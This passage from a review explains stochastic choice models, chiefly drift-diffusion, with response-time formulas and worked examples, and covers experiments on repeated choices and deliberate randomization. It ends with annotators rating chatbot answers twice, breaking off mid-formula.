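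These results are a bigger problem for models of response time than for models of choice. Outside brightness judgments, no consistent finding contradicts a model in which choice consistency depends only on the utility difference, but the findings do contradict such a model of response time. At the same utility difference, people tend to decide faster when they like both options than when they like neither. Someone who infers preference strength from speed will therefore tend to overestimate it in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

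Models that leave out overall value can also produce spurious findings. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which people chose between bundles of abstract images. Apparent evidence that people adjusted their mental effort disappeared once the model included features such as overall value and the extra weight people gave to the better image in each bundle.

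Researchers disagree about why good options speed people up. One theory is that people take less care when they will be happy either way. Shevlin and colleagues tested this by telling participants before some blocks that high-value choices were coming. The warning made people slower than they were in middling blocks, although the effect was statistically clear only for the images. Their *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022) discusses a rival explanation, that high-value options increase motivation instead of making differences in value easier to detect.

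### The small-improvement argument

In all these models, every pair of options has a utility difference, even if nobody can detect it. Some philosophers reject that assumption. Their main argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974, concerns what happens when someone slightly improves one of two very different options. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) states it as follows.

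1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

In Chang's example, A is a career as a corporate lawyer and B is a career as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better. A+ is the legal career with an extra $1,000. The extra money clearly improves the legal career but does not seem to make it better than the philosophy career. If A and B had been exactly equal, anything better than A, including A+, would also have been better than B.

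Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to one with almost no talent, each slightly worse than the one before in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the untalented sculptor, so those two are comparable. If no small step in one respect can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo as well.

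Noise is another possible explanation of the original pattern. In a version of the argument that He and Natenzon attribute to L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still hesitates when the shopkeeper brings out the same bicycle with a bell. Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony are worth exactly 100 each and the bell adds 1. The bicycle with the bell dominates the plain one, so the ratio for that pair is 1. If the sizes of the differences between the bicycle with the bell and the pony add up to 50, the ratio for that pair is only 0.02. On the choice curve used in the table, the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time, but over the pony only 50.5% of the time. The bicycle with the bell is better than the pony, so premise 3 is false, but no one could tell from a handful of choices. If the plain bicycle and the pony are not exactly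 equal, premise 1 is false instead.

Uncertainty about one's own values has the same effect, even without random variation. Someone who doesn't know how much they value income relative to interesting work may think either of two careers could be much better than the other, and an extra $1,000 does little to resolve that uncertainty.

Chang anticipates this kind of objection and replies that ignorance can't explain every case. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea has all the information relevant to comparing their taste, so if they judge that neither tastes better, it is hard to see what they could be missing. Similarly, a hiring committee might study two philosophers' work thoroughly and conclude that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its verdict, and anyone who calls such verdicts mistaken must explain why careful people keep making the same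 mistake. But Chang accepts that people can misjudge tastes when a difference is too small to perceive. People also often reverse their preferences when they choose again between options they have already examined, which gives some further reason for doubt.

She also offers a version that doesn't rely on judgments about particular cases. In it, one career is improved a dollar at a time, from clearly worse than another to clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, some version along the way must be neither. That version can't be exactly equal to the other career, because then taking away 50 cents would make it worse and adding 50 cents would make it better, so a dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. A defender of utility differences would reply that a single dollar can do this, but that the change is too small for anyone to notice. If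 the differences between the careers add up to the equivalent of $40,000, the choice curve in the table implies that a dollar changes the probability of choosing one by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The two accounts could make different predictions about repeated choices. If utility differences always exist, each improvement to an option should make people at least slightly more likely to choose it. If some options are incomparable or on a par, the probability might stay flat over a range of improvements and then jump, although neither incomparability nor parity implies this without a theory of how people choose in such cases. In the lottery experiment, students chose the worse version of the safer lottery over the riskier one 33% of the time, the original about 50% and the improved version 78%. The rise looks gradual, but averages over 21 students would also rise gradually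 if each student's choices jumped at a different point.

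## The drift-diffusion model of close choices

The drift-diffusion model explains the source of the noise in a random-utility model and predicts how long a choice takes. In the model, a person considers pieces of evidence one at a time, some favouring option A and some favouring option B, keeps a running total, and chooses once the total favours one option by a large enough margin. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the standard version in 1978. As *Time will tell* (2018) points out, the model generates random choices and response times from a fixed utility function, so someone's preferences between two flats can stay the same while their choice changes from one day to the next.

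### How evidence builds up

Call the running total X. It starts at 0, and over each short interval dt it changes by

dX = kΔ dt + σ dW.

The term kΔ dt is a steady push towards the better option. The constant k converts the utility difference into a drift rate, which is the average speed at which evidence accumulates. The term σ dW is a random nudge with a mean of zero and a variance of σ² dt, independent of all earlier nudges. If nothing stops the process, X has a mean of kΔt and a standard deviation of σ√t after time t. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation grows with time, so the evidence becomes more reliable. With k, Δ and σ equal to 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 1 after one unit of time, but after four units the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is only 2.

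The person chooses A when X reaches a boundary at +b, and B when it reaches −b. The time this takes is the decision time, and the response time is the decision time plus non-decision time. Starting X at 0 means the person has no initial bias, while starting it closer to one boundary could represent a position effect.

Evidence has no natural unit, so doubling k, σ and b together leaves all choices and decision times unchanged. Researchers must therefore fix one of these quantities before they can estimate the others (Nunez, Srinivasan and Vandekerckhove, 2015, *Individual differences in attention influence perceptual decision making*).

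### The accuracy and time formulas

If A is the better option, so that Δ is positive, the model implies that

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2kbΔ/σ²))

and

mean decision time = (b / kΔ) · tanh(kbΔ/σ²),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows.

The accuracy formula comes from comparing each path of X with its mirror image. Reversing the sign of every movement in a path that ends at +b gives a path that ends at −b at the same moment. Because the drift is towards +b, the original path is more likely than its reflection by a factor of exp(2kbΔ/σ²). This factor is the same for every path that ends at +b, whatever its route or duration, so it equals the overall odds of choosing the better option. Converting those odds into a probability gives the formula.

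The drift-diffusion model produces the logistic choice curve, with a noise scale of s = σ²/(2kb). Choices are therefore more consistent when a person gathers evidence faster (higher k), has less noisy evidence (lower σ), or requires more evidence before choosing (higher b).

The formula for the mean decision time comes from dividing X's average end point by its average speed. X ends at +b with probability P and at −b with probability 1 − P, so its average end point is b(2P − 1), which equals b · tanh(kbΔ/σ²). Its average speed is kΔ. At an exact tie, the average end point and the average speed are both zero, and noise alone carries X to a boundary. The square of X's distance from the start grows by σ² per unit of time on average and must reach b², so the mean decision time is b²/σ².

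The table gives the results when k, b and σ all equal 1.

| Utility difference Δ | Probability of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

As Δ grows, accuracy levels off while mean response time keeps falling. Between Δ = 2 and Δ = 4, accuracy rises by less than two percentage points, but the mean time almost halves. Response times can therefore indicate how strong a preference is even when a person always makes the same choice. Choices are more informative than response times near a tie: between Δ = 0 and Δ = 0.5, accuracy rises by 23 percentage points, while the mean time falls by only 8%.

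In the drift-diffusion model, the response time curve is flat at a tie, where responses are slowest, and steepest where accuracy is about 86%. The logarithmic and exponential curves that researchers have fitted to response times are instead steepest at a tie. Link and Tindall's line judgments can't show which shape is right, because even their hardest pairs, with an accuracy of 80%, were on the steep part of the model's curve.

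Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested whether both formulas hold at once. They used displays in which some dots move together to the left or right while the others move at random. The share of dots moving together replaces Δ. According to the model, when accuracy is 75%, decision time should be 91% of its maximum. For decision time to fall to half its maximum, the share has to be about 3.5 times as large as it is at 75% accuracy. The formulas jointly fitted the accuracy and response times of two monkeys trained on this task. Palmer and colleagues found the same close link between speed and accuracy in people.

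In the dot experiments, researchers controlled the strength of the evidence. When people choose according to taste, researchers usually assume that drift is proportional to the utility difference. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* (Guo, Ikink and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption in some of its models of 125,375 choices by 669 students, who compared €5 now with larger amounts that were delayed or uncertain. Researchers estimate the utilities in such models from the same choices and response times that the models explain, so a good fit supports the model less strongly than it does in the dot experiments.

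### What response times add to choices

Response times can partly resolve the earlier problem of comparing two annotators who prefer the same answer 73% and 88% of the time. Suppose the first has Δ = 0.5 and the other values in the table, which gives a mean decision time of 0.92. Doubling either the drift rate or the boundary would produce the second annotator's 88%, but the mean decision time would be 0.76 with the doubled drift rate and 3.05 with the doubled boundary. Response times can therefore distinguish a higher drift rate from greater caution. They can't show whether the drift rate is higher because the person cares more about the difference (a larger Δ) or turns a given difference into evidence more quickly (a larger k), since only the product kΔ affects behaviour.

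The formulas also help to explain why pairs with equal utility differences can be unequally hard. Shubatt and Yang found that people made more errors and took longer when the advantages and disadvantages of two options nearly cancelled out. A slower drift would produce both effects. With Δ = 1 and noise variance σ² = 1, accuracy is 88% and the mean time is 0.76. Halving the drift rate lowers accuracy to 73% and raises the mean time to 0.92. Doubling the noise variance instead gives the same accuracy but lowers the mean time to 0.46, because larger random movements reach a boundary sooner. Unless people also raise their boundaries, difficult tradeoffs therefore seem to slow the drift, as if people extracted useful evidence more slowly.

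### Why decision times are skewed

The model predicts widely varying response times even when the same person chooses repeatedly between the same two options. Few decisions are very fast, because X takes time to reach a boundary. But X can stay between the boundaries for a long time, which gives the distribution a long right tail. At an exact tie in the worked example, the mean is 1.00 but the median is only 0.76, and about 11% of decisions take more than twice the mean.

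Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, derive formulas for the spread and skewness of the model's decision times. At an exact tie, the standard deviation is √(2/3), or about 82%, of the mean. When Δ = 4 in the worked example, it is about 50%. Close choices are therefore slower, and their decision times vary more, both in absolute terms and relative to the mean. They suggest using the 82% figure to estimate non-decision time. For choices near a tie, a researcher can subtract increasing amounts from the response times until the standard deviation is 82% of the mean.

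So much variation would explain why a single response time is weak evidence of how close a choice was. In the worked example, a tie takes longer than a choice with Δ = 1 only 59% of the time, and longer than one with Δ = 4 about 90% of the time. Duffy and Smith's two-line experiment allows a rough check of this calculation. People in it were close to chance on one-pixel differences and 99.58% accurate on 40-pixel ones. From those accuracy figures alone, the model predicts that a choice with a one-pixel difference will take longer than one with a 40-pixel difference 81% of the time. The estimate from the regressions of response time is a little under 80%. The check is rough because it pools people with different levels of accuracy, but no extra source of noise seems necessary.

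### Slow errors

The mirror-image argument also implies, often falsely, that wrong choices have the same distribution of response times as correct ones. This follows because each path to the wrong boundary has a reflection that reaches the correct boundary at the same moment, and the relative probability of the two paths doesn't depend on how long they take. In the two-line experiment, however, wrong choices took longer, even after allowing for the size of the difference. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* reports that slow errors are common when people can respond in their own time, and *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* finds that the basic model fits neither species.

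Ratcliff's extended model explains slow errors by letting the drift rate vary between occasions. Suppose a person's effective Δ for a pair is 2 half the time and 0 the other half, perhaps because their attention lapses or because they weigh the options' attributes differently from day to day. With the other values as in the table, nearly all the errors come from the slow occasions with no drift, and most of the correct choices come from the faster occasions with strong drift. Errors therefore take 0.98 units of time on average and correct choices take 0.66, although at either drift rate the two are equally fast on average.

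Variation in the starting point has the opposite effect and makes errors fast. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that most errors then happen when X starts close to the wrong boundary. *Vision for the blind* describes data with both fast and slow errors, which researchers explain by combining the two kinds of variation.

This flexibility makes the model harder to test. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, object that the extra parameters lack a natural interpretation. They also cite a proof by Jones and Dzhafarov that a model with no noise within a decision can match any data if the accumulation process can vary without restriction between decisions. Ratcliff's model avoids this problem by limiting the variation to particular distributions, so its predictions depend partly on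 which distributions are assumed.

### A chooser who does not know the utility difference

Fudenberg and colleagues explain slow errors by letting the boundary change during a decision. If the boundary at time t is b(t), the odds that a choice made at that moment is correct are exp(2kΔb(t)/σ²). With Δ = 1 and the other values as in the table, choices are correct 88% of the time at a boundary of 1 and 73% at a boundary of 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pair, accuracy falls with decision time if and only if the boundary falls.

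Suppose someone wants to choose well but loses a fixed amount of utility with each second of thought. Whether a falling boundary makes sense for them depends on what they know at the start. If they know that one option is better by exactly 1 but don't know which, and the evidence is evenly balanced after a long time, they must conclude that the noise has cancelled the drift. Their beliefs are then the same as at the start, so they have the same reason to continue, and the best boundary is constant. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a version of this problem in 1947.

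A person choosing between two flats or two desserts usually doesn't know how much better one is than the other. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the person starts with a normal distribution of beliefs about the utility of each option and updates it as evidence arrives. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably similar. Suppose the person's initial beliefs about Δ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k = σ = 1. If X is at 0 after 3 units of time, the person still estimates Δ at 0, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.5. If X is at 0 after 15 units, the standard deviation is 0.25. Choosing the wrong option would then probably lose the person little utility, so it is better to stop than to spend more time gathering evidence.

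The evidence boundary therefore falls to zero in the long run. Fudenberg and colleagues show that for long decisions it is approximately

b(t) = 1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²)),

where c is the cost per unit of time, σ₀² is the initial variance of the person's beliefs about each option, and α measures the noise in the evidence about each option. Late in a decision, doubling the time spent roughly halves the evidence required. It also cuts the estimated utility difference at which the person stops to about a quarter, because each piece of evidence changes a well-informed estimate less.

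For some values of the cost and noise, the best boundary rises before it falls, so accuracy on a particular pair can rise with decision time for a while. But if the person's initial beliefs match the range of pairs they face, accuracy across all the pairs never rises with decision time. Quick choices are more accurate because people stop early when the evidence happens to be clear, which is more likely when the options are far apart in utility. Anyone forced to continue would still choose better on average, because they would have more evidence.

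### Testing for a falling boundary

Fudenberg and colleagues fitted boundaries to data from the food-choice experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, treating the difference between a person's ratings of two foods as Δ. A falling boundary fitted significantly better than a constant one for 36 of 39 people. The form 1/(g + ht), where g and h are constants, fitted better than an exponential decline for 30 of the 39. The raw times gave a weaker result, because only 12 people had a statistically significant difference between their average times for correct and incorrect choices, although all 12 were faster when correct.

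Variation in the drift rate could also explain these results, without a falling boundary. Ratings are noisy, so two pairs with the same rating difference can have different true utility differences. The drift rate then varies among pairs that look equally difficult, and slower choices can be less accurate even with a constant boundary. Suppose that Δ varies across pairs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while k, σ and a constant boundary all equal 1. Choices made after 0.25 units of time are right 81% of the time, and those made after 3 units are right 69% of the time. The simulations in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* confirm that variation in drift can mimic a falling boundary.

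Rahul Bhui's 2018 experiment, described by Fudenberg and colleagues, avoids the noise in ratings. People judged the direction of moving dots and earned an amount proportional to the number of dots moving in the direction they chose, so the experimenter knew the payoff difference on every trial. Faster decisions were more accurate, and the falling boundary fitted the data better than a constant one. This is stronger evidence, although people's attention, and with it their drift rate, could still have varied between trials. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) also reports patterns in the timing of chess moves that are consistent with players being unsure how much better one move is than another.

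Fudenberg and colleagues show that any boundary is optimal for some cost of time, if that cost can change in any way during a decision. So even clear evidence that the boundary falls would not prove that people stop at the best time. The paper's theory makes testable predictions only because it also assumes a constant cost of time and specific initial beliefs.

### Why people spend the most time where it matters least

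People spend longest choosing between nearly equal options, even though they lose almost nothing by picking the worse one. In the two-line experiment, people spent about five seconds longer when the lines differed by one pixel, worth at most ten cents, than when they differed by 40 pixels, worth up to $4.

In the worked example, deliberating instead of flipping a coin raises the average payoff by 0.12 when Δ = 0.5 and by 2.00 when Δ = 4. The close choice also takes longer, so its gain per unit of time is only 1/64 as large.

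Someone who knew the size of the utility difference in advance would decide almost immediately when the options were nearly tied. Suppose that k = σ = 1 and each unit of time spent deciding lowers utility by 0.1. If the person knows that the options differ by 1, their best boundary is about 1.3, and the choice takes 1.2 units of time on average. If they know that the options differ by 0.1, their best boundary is about 0.025, and they should in effect flip a coin, taking less than a thousandth of a unit on average. Response times usually peak at a tie, which suggests that people either don't know how close a choice is when they begin or fail to use what they know.

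In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, people don't know at the start how much two options differ in utility. They spend some of their time on a near-tie discovering that it is one, and they can't save that time without also rushing choices that would have turned out to matter. The model also implies that people take longer when they expect larger differences. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a choice between two houses and a choice between two lunches, with the same utility difference in each. People should spend longer on the houses, because houses can differ much more in value and the person doesn't yet know that these two are close.

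Some evidence suggests that people ration their time sensibly. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, asked people to make 27 choices between earlier and later payments. A model in which people allocate time optimally explained 54% of the variance in average decision time. But a drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary also predicts slower choices when values are close, so the result doesn't show that people stop at the right moment. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) found that people decided faster, and made more errors, when time cost them more. A rational chooser would do the same, but Hausfeld and Resnjanskij acknowledge that long decisions between lotteries of similar utility appear to conflict with their theory.

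Uncertainty about Δ can explain why near-ties take the longest, but it doesn't justify unlimited extra time. In experiments, cutting people off when they take too long can improve how they allocate their time, which is evidence that they spend too much of it on close choices. Long response times on hard trials are less puzzling in tasks that pay the same for every correct answer, as many perception experiments do. A mistake on a hard trial then loses the same payment as one on an easy trial, although extra time is still less productive when the evidence is weak.

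### Attention and rival accumulator models

In the basic model, the drift rate depends only on the difference between the utilities, so the model can't explain why people choose faster between two good options than between two poor ones with the same utility difference. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel proposed a version in which the drift rate also depends on which option a person is looking at. While they look at A, the drift rate is k(u(A) − θu(B)), and while they look at B, it is k(θu(A) − u(B)), where θ is between 0 and 1 and discounts the utility of the option they are not looking at.

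If the person looks at both options equally, the average drift is still proportional to Δ. But the drift swings as they shift their gaze, and it swings more when both options are worth more. With k = 1 and θ = 0.5, two options worth 2 each give a drift of +1 or −1, while two options worth 8 each give +4 or −4. Larger swings tend to bring X to a boundary sooner, which fits Pirrone and colleagues' results for equal options.

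People also look longer at the item they go on to choose, as *The framing of choice nudges prolonged processing* notes. The attention-weighted model predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if people looked more at what they already preferred. Optimal learning doesn't explain the pattern, because in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a person who can divide their attention freely learns fastest by giving both options equal attention.

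Other models replace the single total with a separate total for each option, and the first total to reach its boundary determines the choice. If the totals grow independently, those for two good options both rise quickly and the choice is fast, which again fits the effect of overall value. But a faster choice leaves less time for the better option's total to pull ahead, so accuracy should fall if the noise stays the same. Pirrone and colleagues found such a fall consistently only in brightness judgments, so models with independent totals explain those judgments better than they explain preferences.

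The totals can also suppress each other. *Six of one, half dozen of the other* points out that this suppression can prolong decisions between equal options, whereas random noise soon separates independent totals. Slow decisions between nearly equal options can't by themselves distinguish the models, since the basic drift-diffusion model predicts them without any suppression. Varying the utility difference and the overall value separately is a better test, because the models predict different effects of overall value.

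Another group of models does not assume that people first give each option an overall utility. In these models, people compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays, and each comparison contributes to the drift. Guo and colleagues note that simple models of this kind often fit choices between earlier and later payments better than models that compute a discounted value for each option. If people do choose this way, the utility difference is a summary the researcher calculates afterwards, and two pairs with the same Δ can have different drift rates.

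## What happens when people face the same pair twice

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people who faced the same ten pairs of gambles 20 times each often changed their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, call this the first report of such reversals and list many replications, including Colin Camerer's in 1989 and John Hey and Chris Orme's in 1994. People still change their answers when they get no feedback and so can't learn from trying both options.

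Experiments with different numbers of repeats can be compared by how often any two of a person's choices on the same pair differ. In the lottery experiment that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran in Zurich, about 19% of the sets of four choices contained a reversal, but any two choices differed 10.3% of the time, as calculated from the full table of results. Agranov and Ortoleva's 80 students in Los Angeles faced each pair three times and were inconsistent on about a fifth of pairs, which works out at about 13% for any two choices.

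Both averages combine pairs with very different results. The Zurich students were inconsistent 50.49% of the time on the pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva had labelled hard, which were close in utility, and 1.46% of the time on the easy pairs. On 30 new pairs, most of them in between, the rate was 16.21%. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani had found the same link between consistency and preference strength in papers from 2021 and 2022, which also estimated utilities from separate choices. As with response times, averages are much easier to predict than single cases. Across the 37 Zurich pairs, average consistency correlated at 0.71 with the average utility difference. But utility differences explained only about 5% of the variation in how consistently individual students chose on individual pairs.

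The surrounding questions do not seem to cause the reversals. Spicer and Sanborn controlled the order of trials in two experiments on risky choice and found strong evidence that order had no effect on consistency. This suggests that the variation comes from within the person.

### Four explanations

In the basic random-utility model, people can choose differently the second time because a new error is added to the utility difference each time they choose. They may also occasionally lapse and pick at random, however large the utility difference. Their preferences may change between occasions, so that each choice matches what they prefer at the time, or they may deliberately give different answers.

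One of Agranov and Ortoleva's pairs illustrates how changing preferences could reverse a choice. Each lottery listed four amounts in tokens worth five cents each, and a roll of a four-sided die picked one. One lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens, and the other paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. For someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff, the two are almost equal, with average utilities of 6.82 and 6.85. The same person would prefer the first, safer lottery on a day when they felt slightly more cautious. The variation need not look random to the person choosing. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) points out that it may come from a part of their utility that an observer can't see.

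All but one of these explanations predict many reversals on near-ties. They differ more on dominated pairs, where one lottery is plainly better than the other.

| Explanation | Near-ties | Dominated pairs with a small utility difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to utility | Many reversals | As many as on any other pair with the same difference |
| Occasional lapses | Few reversals | The same low rate |
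| Preferences that vary between occasions | Many, if a small change in taste reverses the ranking | None |
| Deliberate randomization | Many, if a mixture appeals more than either option | None |

Two pairs from the Los Angeles experiment provide a sharp comparison. In one, students chose between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103, and none of the 80 ever changed their answer. In the other, the expected values differed by almost the same amount, 5.5 tokens, but neither lottery dominated, and 45% of the students were inconsistent. (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the differences in this experiment in dollars, but they were in tokens. The hard pairs differed by at most 36 cents and the easy ones by 75 cents to $3.)

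Noise that shrinks when two options are similar, as in the models that He and Natenzon study, can produce that contrast, but noise with a fixed scale can't. The comparison is also an easy test of dominance, since people can see that 103 is more than 98 without thinking about risk. When the students chose between 17 tokens for sure and a lottery that paid 17 or 18, 6% were inconsistent, which is still far below 45% even though the expected values differed by only half a token.

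Lapses occur, but they are too rare to explain the reversals on hard pairs. In Zurich, 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent on the one dominated pair. Choosing the worse lottery about 1% of the time would produce that rate, but it would make students inconsistent on only about 4% of the hard pairs, and the observed figure was about half.

Varying preferences and deliberate randomization both fit the results so far. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues favour models in which a parameter such as risk aversion varies, partly because these models rule out choosing a dominated lottery.

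### Choosing differently on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva tried to separate the two by repeating questions immediately. In the first part of the experiment, repeats were far apart and unannounced. They then asked seven of the ten questions again, three times in a row, and told the students in advance that they would. They assumed that a person's tastes would not change within seconds, and that someone who had just weighed two lotteries would not weigh them again. Under those assumptions, neither varying preferences nor the drift-diffusion model allows any reversals.

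Even when the repeats came in a row, 71% of the students reversed at least once, compared with 90% when the repeats were far apart. The difference was smaller for individual pairs. Averaged over the four hard pairs, 41% of students were inconsistent when the repeats came in a row and 46% when they did not.

When the repeats came in a row, the reversals were also concentrated in certain students. If every student had been equally likely to reverse on a given hard pair, independently of the other pairs, we would expect 88% to reverse on at least one of the four, based on the reversal rate for each pair. In fact, 70% did. For distant repeats, the same calculation gives 91%, close to the actual 90%. We would expect this pattern if some people like to mix their answers and others don't, but some students may just have made a point of repeating their answers.

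In an additional distant repeat of each question, students could pay one token for the computer to flip a coin between the lotteries. Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay, because the average of two utilities can't exceed the larger one, but 29% of the students bought a coin flip at least once. When asked why they had given different answers in a row, 79% of the students who had done so said it was deliberate, and most of these mentioned hedging, diversification or how risky the options were. Only 12% said they had changed their minds.

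People also reversed their choices when the stakes were larger and when the options weren't gambles. In follow-up experiments with three consecutive repeats of a single question, 13 of 26 students reversed when choosing between lotteries with ten times the stakes, as did 16 of 47 choosing between payment schedules and 24 of 57 choosing how to divide money among three people.

Hedging makes some sense because one randomly selected question determined the payment. If one of a student's three answers about the same pair was selected, choosing A twice and B once meant a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Agranov and Ortoleva illustrate the appeal with a model of someone who is unsure which utility function to use and values each lottery by its worst case. Suppose A is worth $12 under one function and $8 under another, while B is worth $8 under the first and $12 under the second.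 Each lottery alone is worth $8 in the worst case, but an even mixture is worth roughly $10 under both functions.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, in *Deliberately Stochastic*, show that a preference for mixing can also make people more likely to choose an existing option when a new one is added, because the two work well together in a mixture. Random-utility models rule this out.

The main conclusion of the experiment with immediate repeats depends on assumptions about timing. If people evaluate the lotteries afresh each time, ordinary noise can produce reversals even on immediate repeats, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge. They reply that the median response time on hard pairs fell from seven seconds on the first question to two on the repeats, about the time needed to move the mouse and click. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that familiarity with the lotteries could also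 save time without changing how people decide. Still, two seconds is little time to evaluate eight possible payoffs afresh, so the timing favours Agranov and Ortoleva's interpretation.

### Testing deliberate randomization against preference strength

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when an experimenter draws attention to the possibility. In their *Management Science* paper, they ask whether this preference explains why people reverse their choices when repeated pairs are scattered and unannounced.

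After the Zurich students had chosen four times from each of the 37 pairs, they chose an urn of four balls for each pair. A ball drawn from the urn would determine which lottery they received. They could choose an urn with balls for only one lottery or with any mixture of the two, so every possible split of their four earlier choices had a matching urn. They chose a mixture 24.80% of the time, and more often when the lotteries were closer in utility.

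If students had reversed their choices to obtain a mixture, the split in their earlier choices should have matched the split in the urn they later chose. It did in only 15.24% of the 945 cases where a student chose a mixed urn. This is a strict test, because someone who wanted an even split and chose at random all four times, with equal probability, would pick each lottery exactly twice in only 37.5% of cases. But if every student had randomized with the probabilities they later chose, about 41% of the cases would still have matched.

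The same data pose two more problems for the deliberate account. In 61% of the cases with a mixed urn, the student had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times, whereas the mental-coin version predicts 25%. In about half the cases where a student had reversed their choice, the student later turned down a free mixture of the same two lotteries.

Students reversed their choices most on the pairs for which they most often wanted a mixture, with a correlation of 0.97 between the pair averages. A small utility difference could cause both. To test part of this explanation, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 225 people online a free coin flip as a third option and halved every payoff in some questions, which brought the lotteries closer in value. The share of coin flips rose from 4.66% to 5.48%, a small but statistically significant increase.

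In another online experiment, 221 people answered seven lottery questions four times without a coin and four times with one. They were inconsistent in 32.26% of cases without the coin. They chose the coin 11.89% of the time when it was free and 4.48% when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Of those who noticed the repeats, 84% said they had tried to be consistent. Among the 31 who had not tried, 12 described changing their minds and 10 described hedging.

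How often people choose a mixture clearly depends on how the experimenter offers it, since the Zurich students chose mixed urns far more often than people online chose free coin flips. Two recent experiments also reach different conclusions about how common deliberate mixing is. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) found that fewer than 15% of observations fitted a strict preference for mixing. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated Agranov and Ortoleva's reversals and argues that task difficulty can't explain them. It found more randomization when salient attributes, such as the probabilities of extreme payoffs, conflicted. But in Shubatt and Yang's account, such conflicts are part of what makes a comparison hard, so the disagreement may partly concern what counts as difficulty.

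Some people mix their answers on purpose, especially when they know a question is about to repeat, but the urn data make it unlikely that deliberate mixing causes most reversals in ordinary experiments.

### A button for indifference

Duffy and Smith tested the explanations where noise is greatest by showing 113 people pairs of lines. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the shorter one was between 210 and 239. Each person judged each pair five times with only the two lines as options, and five times with a third option, a button that let the computer flip a coin. They knew that one line was always longer. Choosing a line that was one pixel too short cost them 33 cents if that trial counted for payment.

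At the one-pixel gap, people who had to choose a line picked the longer one 49.7% of the time, so they couldn't reliably see the difference. Pressing the button carried no penalty, yet people pressed it on only 18.6% of trials at that gap. One person pressed it all five times, and 55 never did.

This is hard to reconcile with two simple theories. If the noise in a random-utility model is continuous, the options almost never feel exactly equal, so nobody should press the indifference button. In the theory of semiorders, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1956, people are indifferent whenever a difference is too small to notice. If that threshold is fixed and there is no noise, a person should press the button either every time or never at a given gap. But 57 of the 58 people who pressed it at the one-pixel gap also chose a line at least once.

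Combining the two ideas works better. Suppose people perceive the difference with noise and press the button when the perceived difference is smaller than some margin. With logistic noise of scale s, a margin of about 0.38s gives the observed 18.6%, and the same person would press the button on some trials but not others. If everyone had the same margin and noise, however, about 40 people would never have pressed it at this gap, and about five would have pressed it at least three times. The actual numbers were 55 and 13, so people probably differ in how willing they are to call a tie.

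The model also predicts too few button presses on easier pairs. When the gap was 20 pixels, people chose the longer line 96.5% of the time. From this, the model predicts that they would press the button on about 2.6% of trials, but they pressed it on 6%. Some of these presses may reflect a liking for the coin itself, since risk-averse people and those who expected the coin to land in their favour used it more.

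The experiment is also evidence against deliberate randomization. At the one-pixel gap, people forced to choose split almost evenly between the lines, but most did not take an even mixture when they could have it for free. They seem to have acted on a momentary impression that one line was longer.

The button may also have removed some guesses. When it was available and people still chose a line at the one-pixel gap, they were right 56% of the time. Accuracy barely improved at the two-pixel gap, so the one-pixel improvement could be chance.

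### Annotators who judge the same answers twice

People who compare language-model answers seldom see the same pair again, but some participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did. The study tested whether people prefer answers that use personal information a chatbot has remembered about them. Participants saw two answers to one of their own past questions and rated one "much better" or "slightly better", or called the two "about the same". Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier ratings.

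They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 cases (68%). They did so in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) when they had first called that answer slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (73.9%) when they had first called it much better.

Solving the repeat-agreement formula for the probability p of choosing the favoured answer gives

p = ½(1 + √(2r − 1)),

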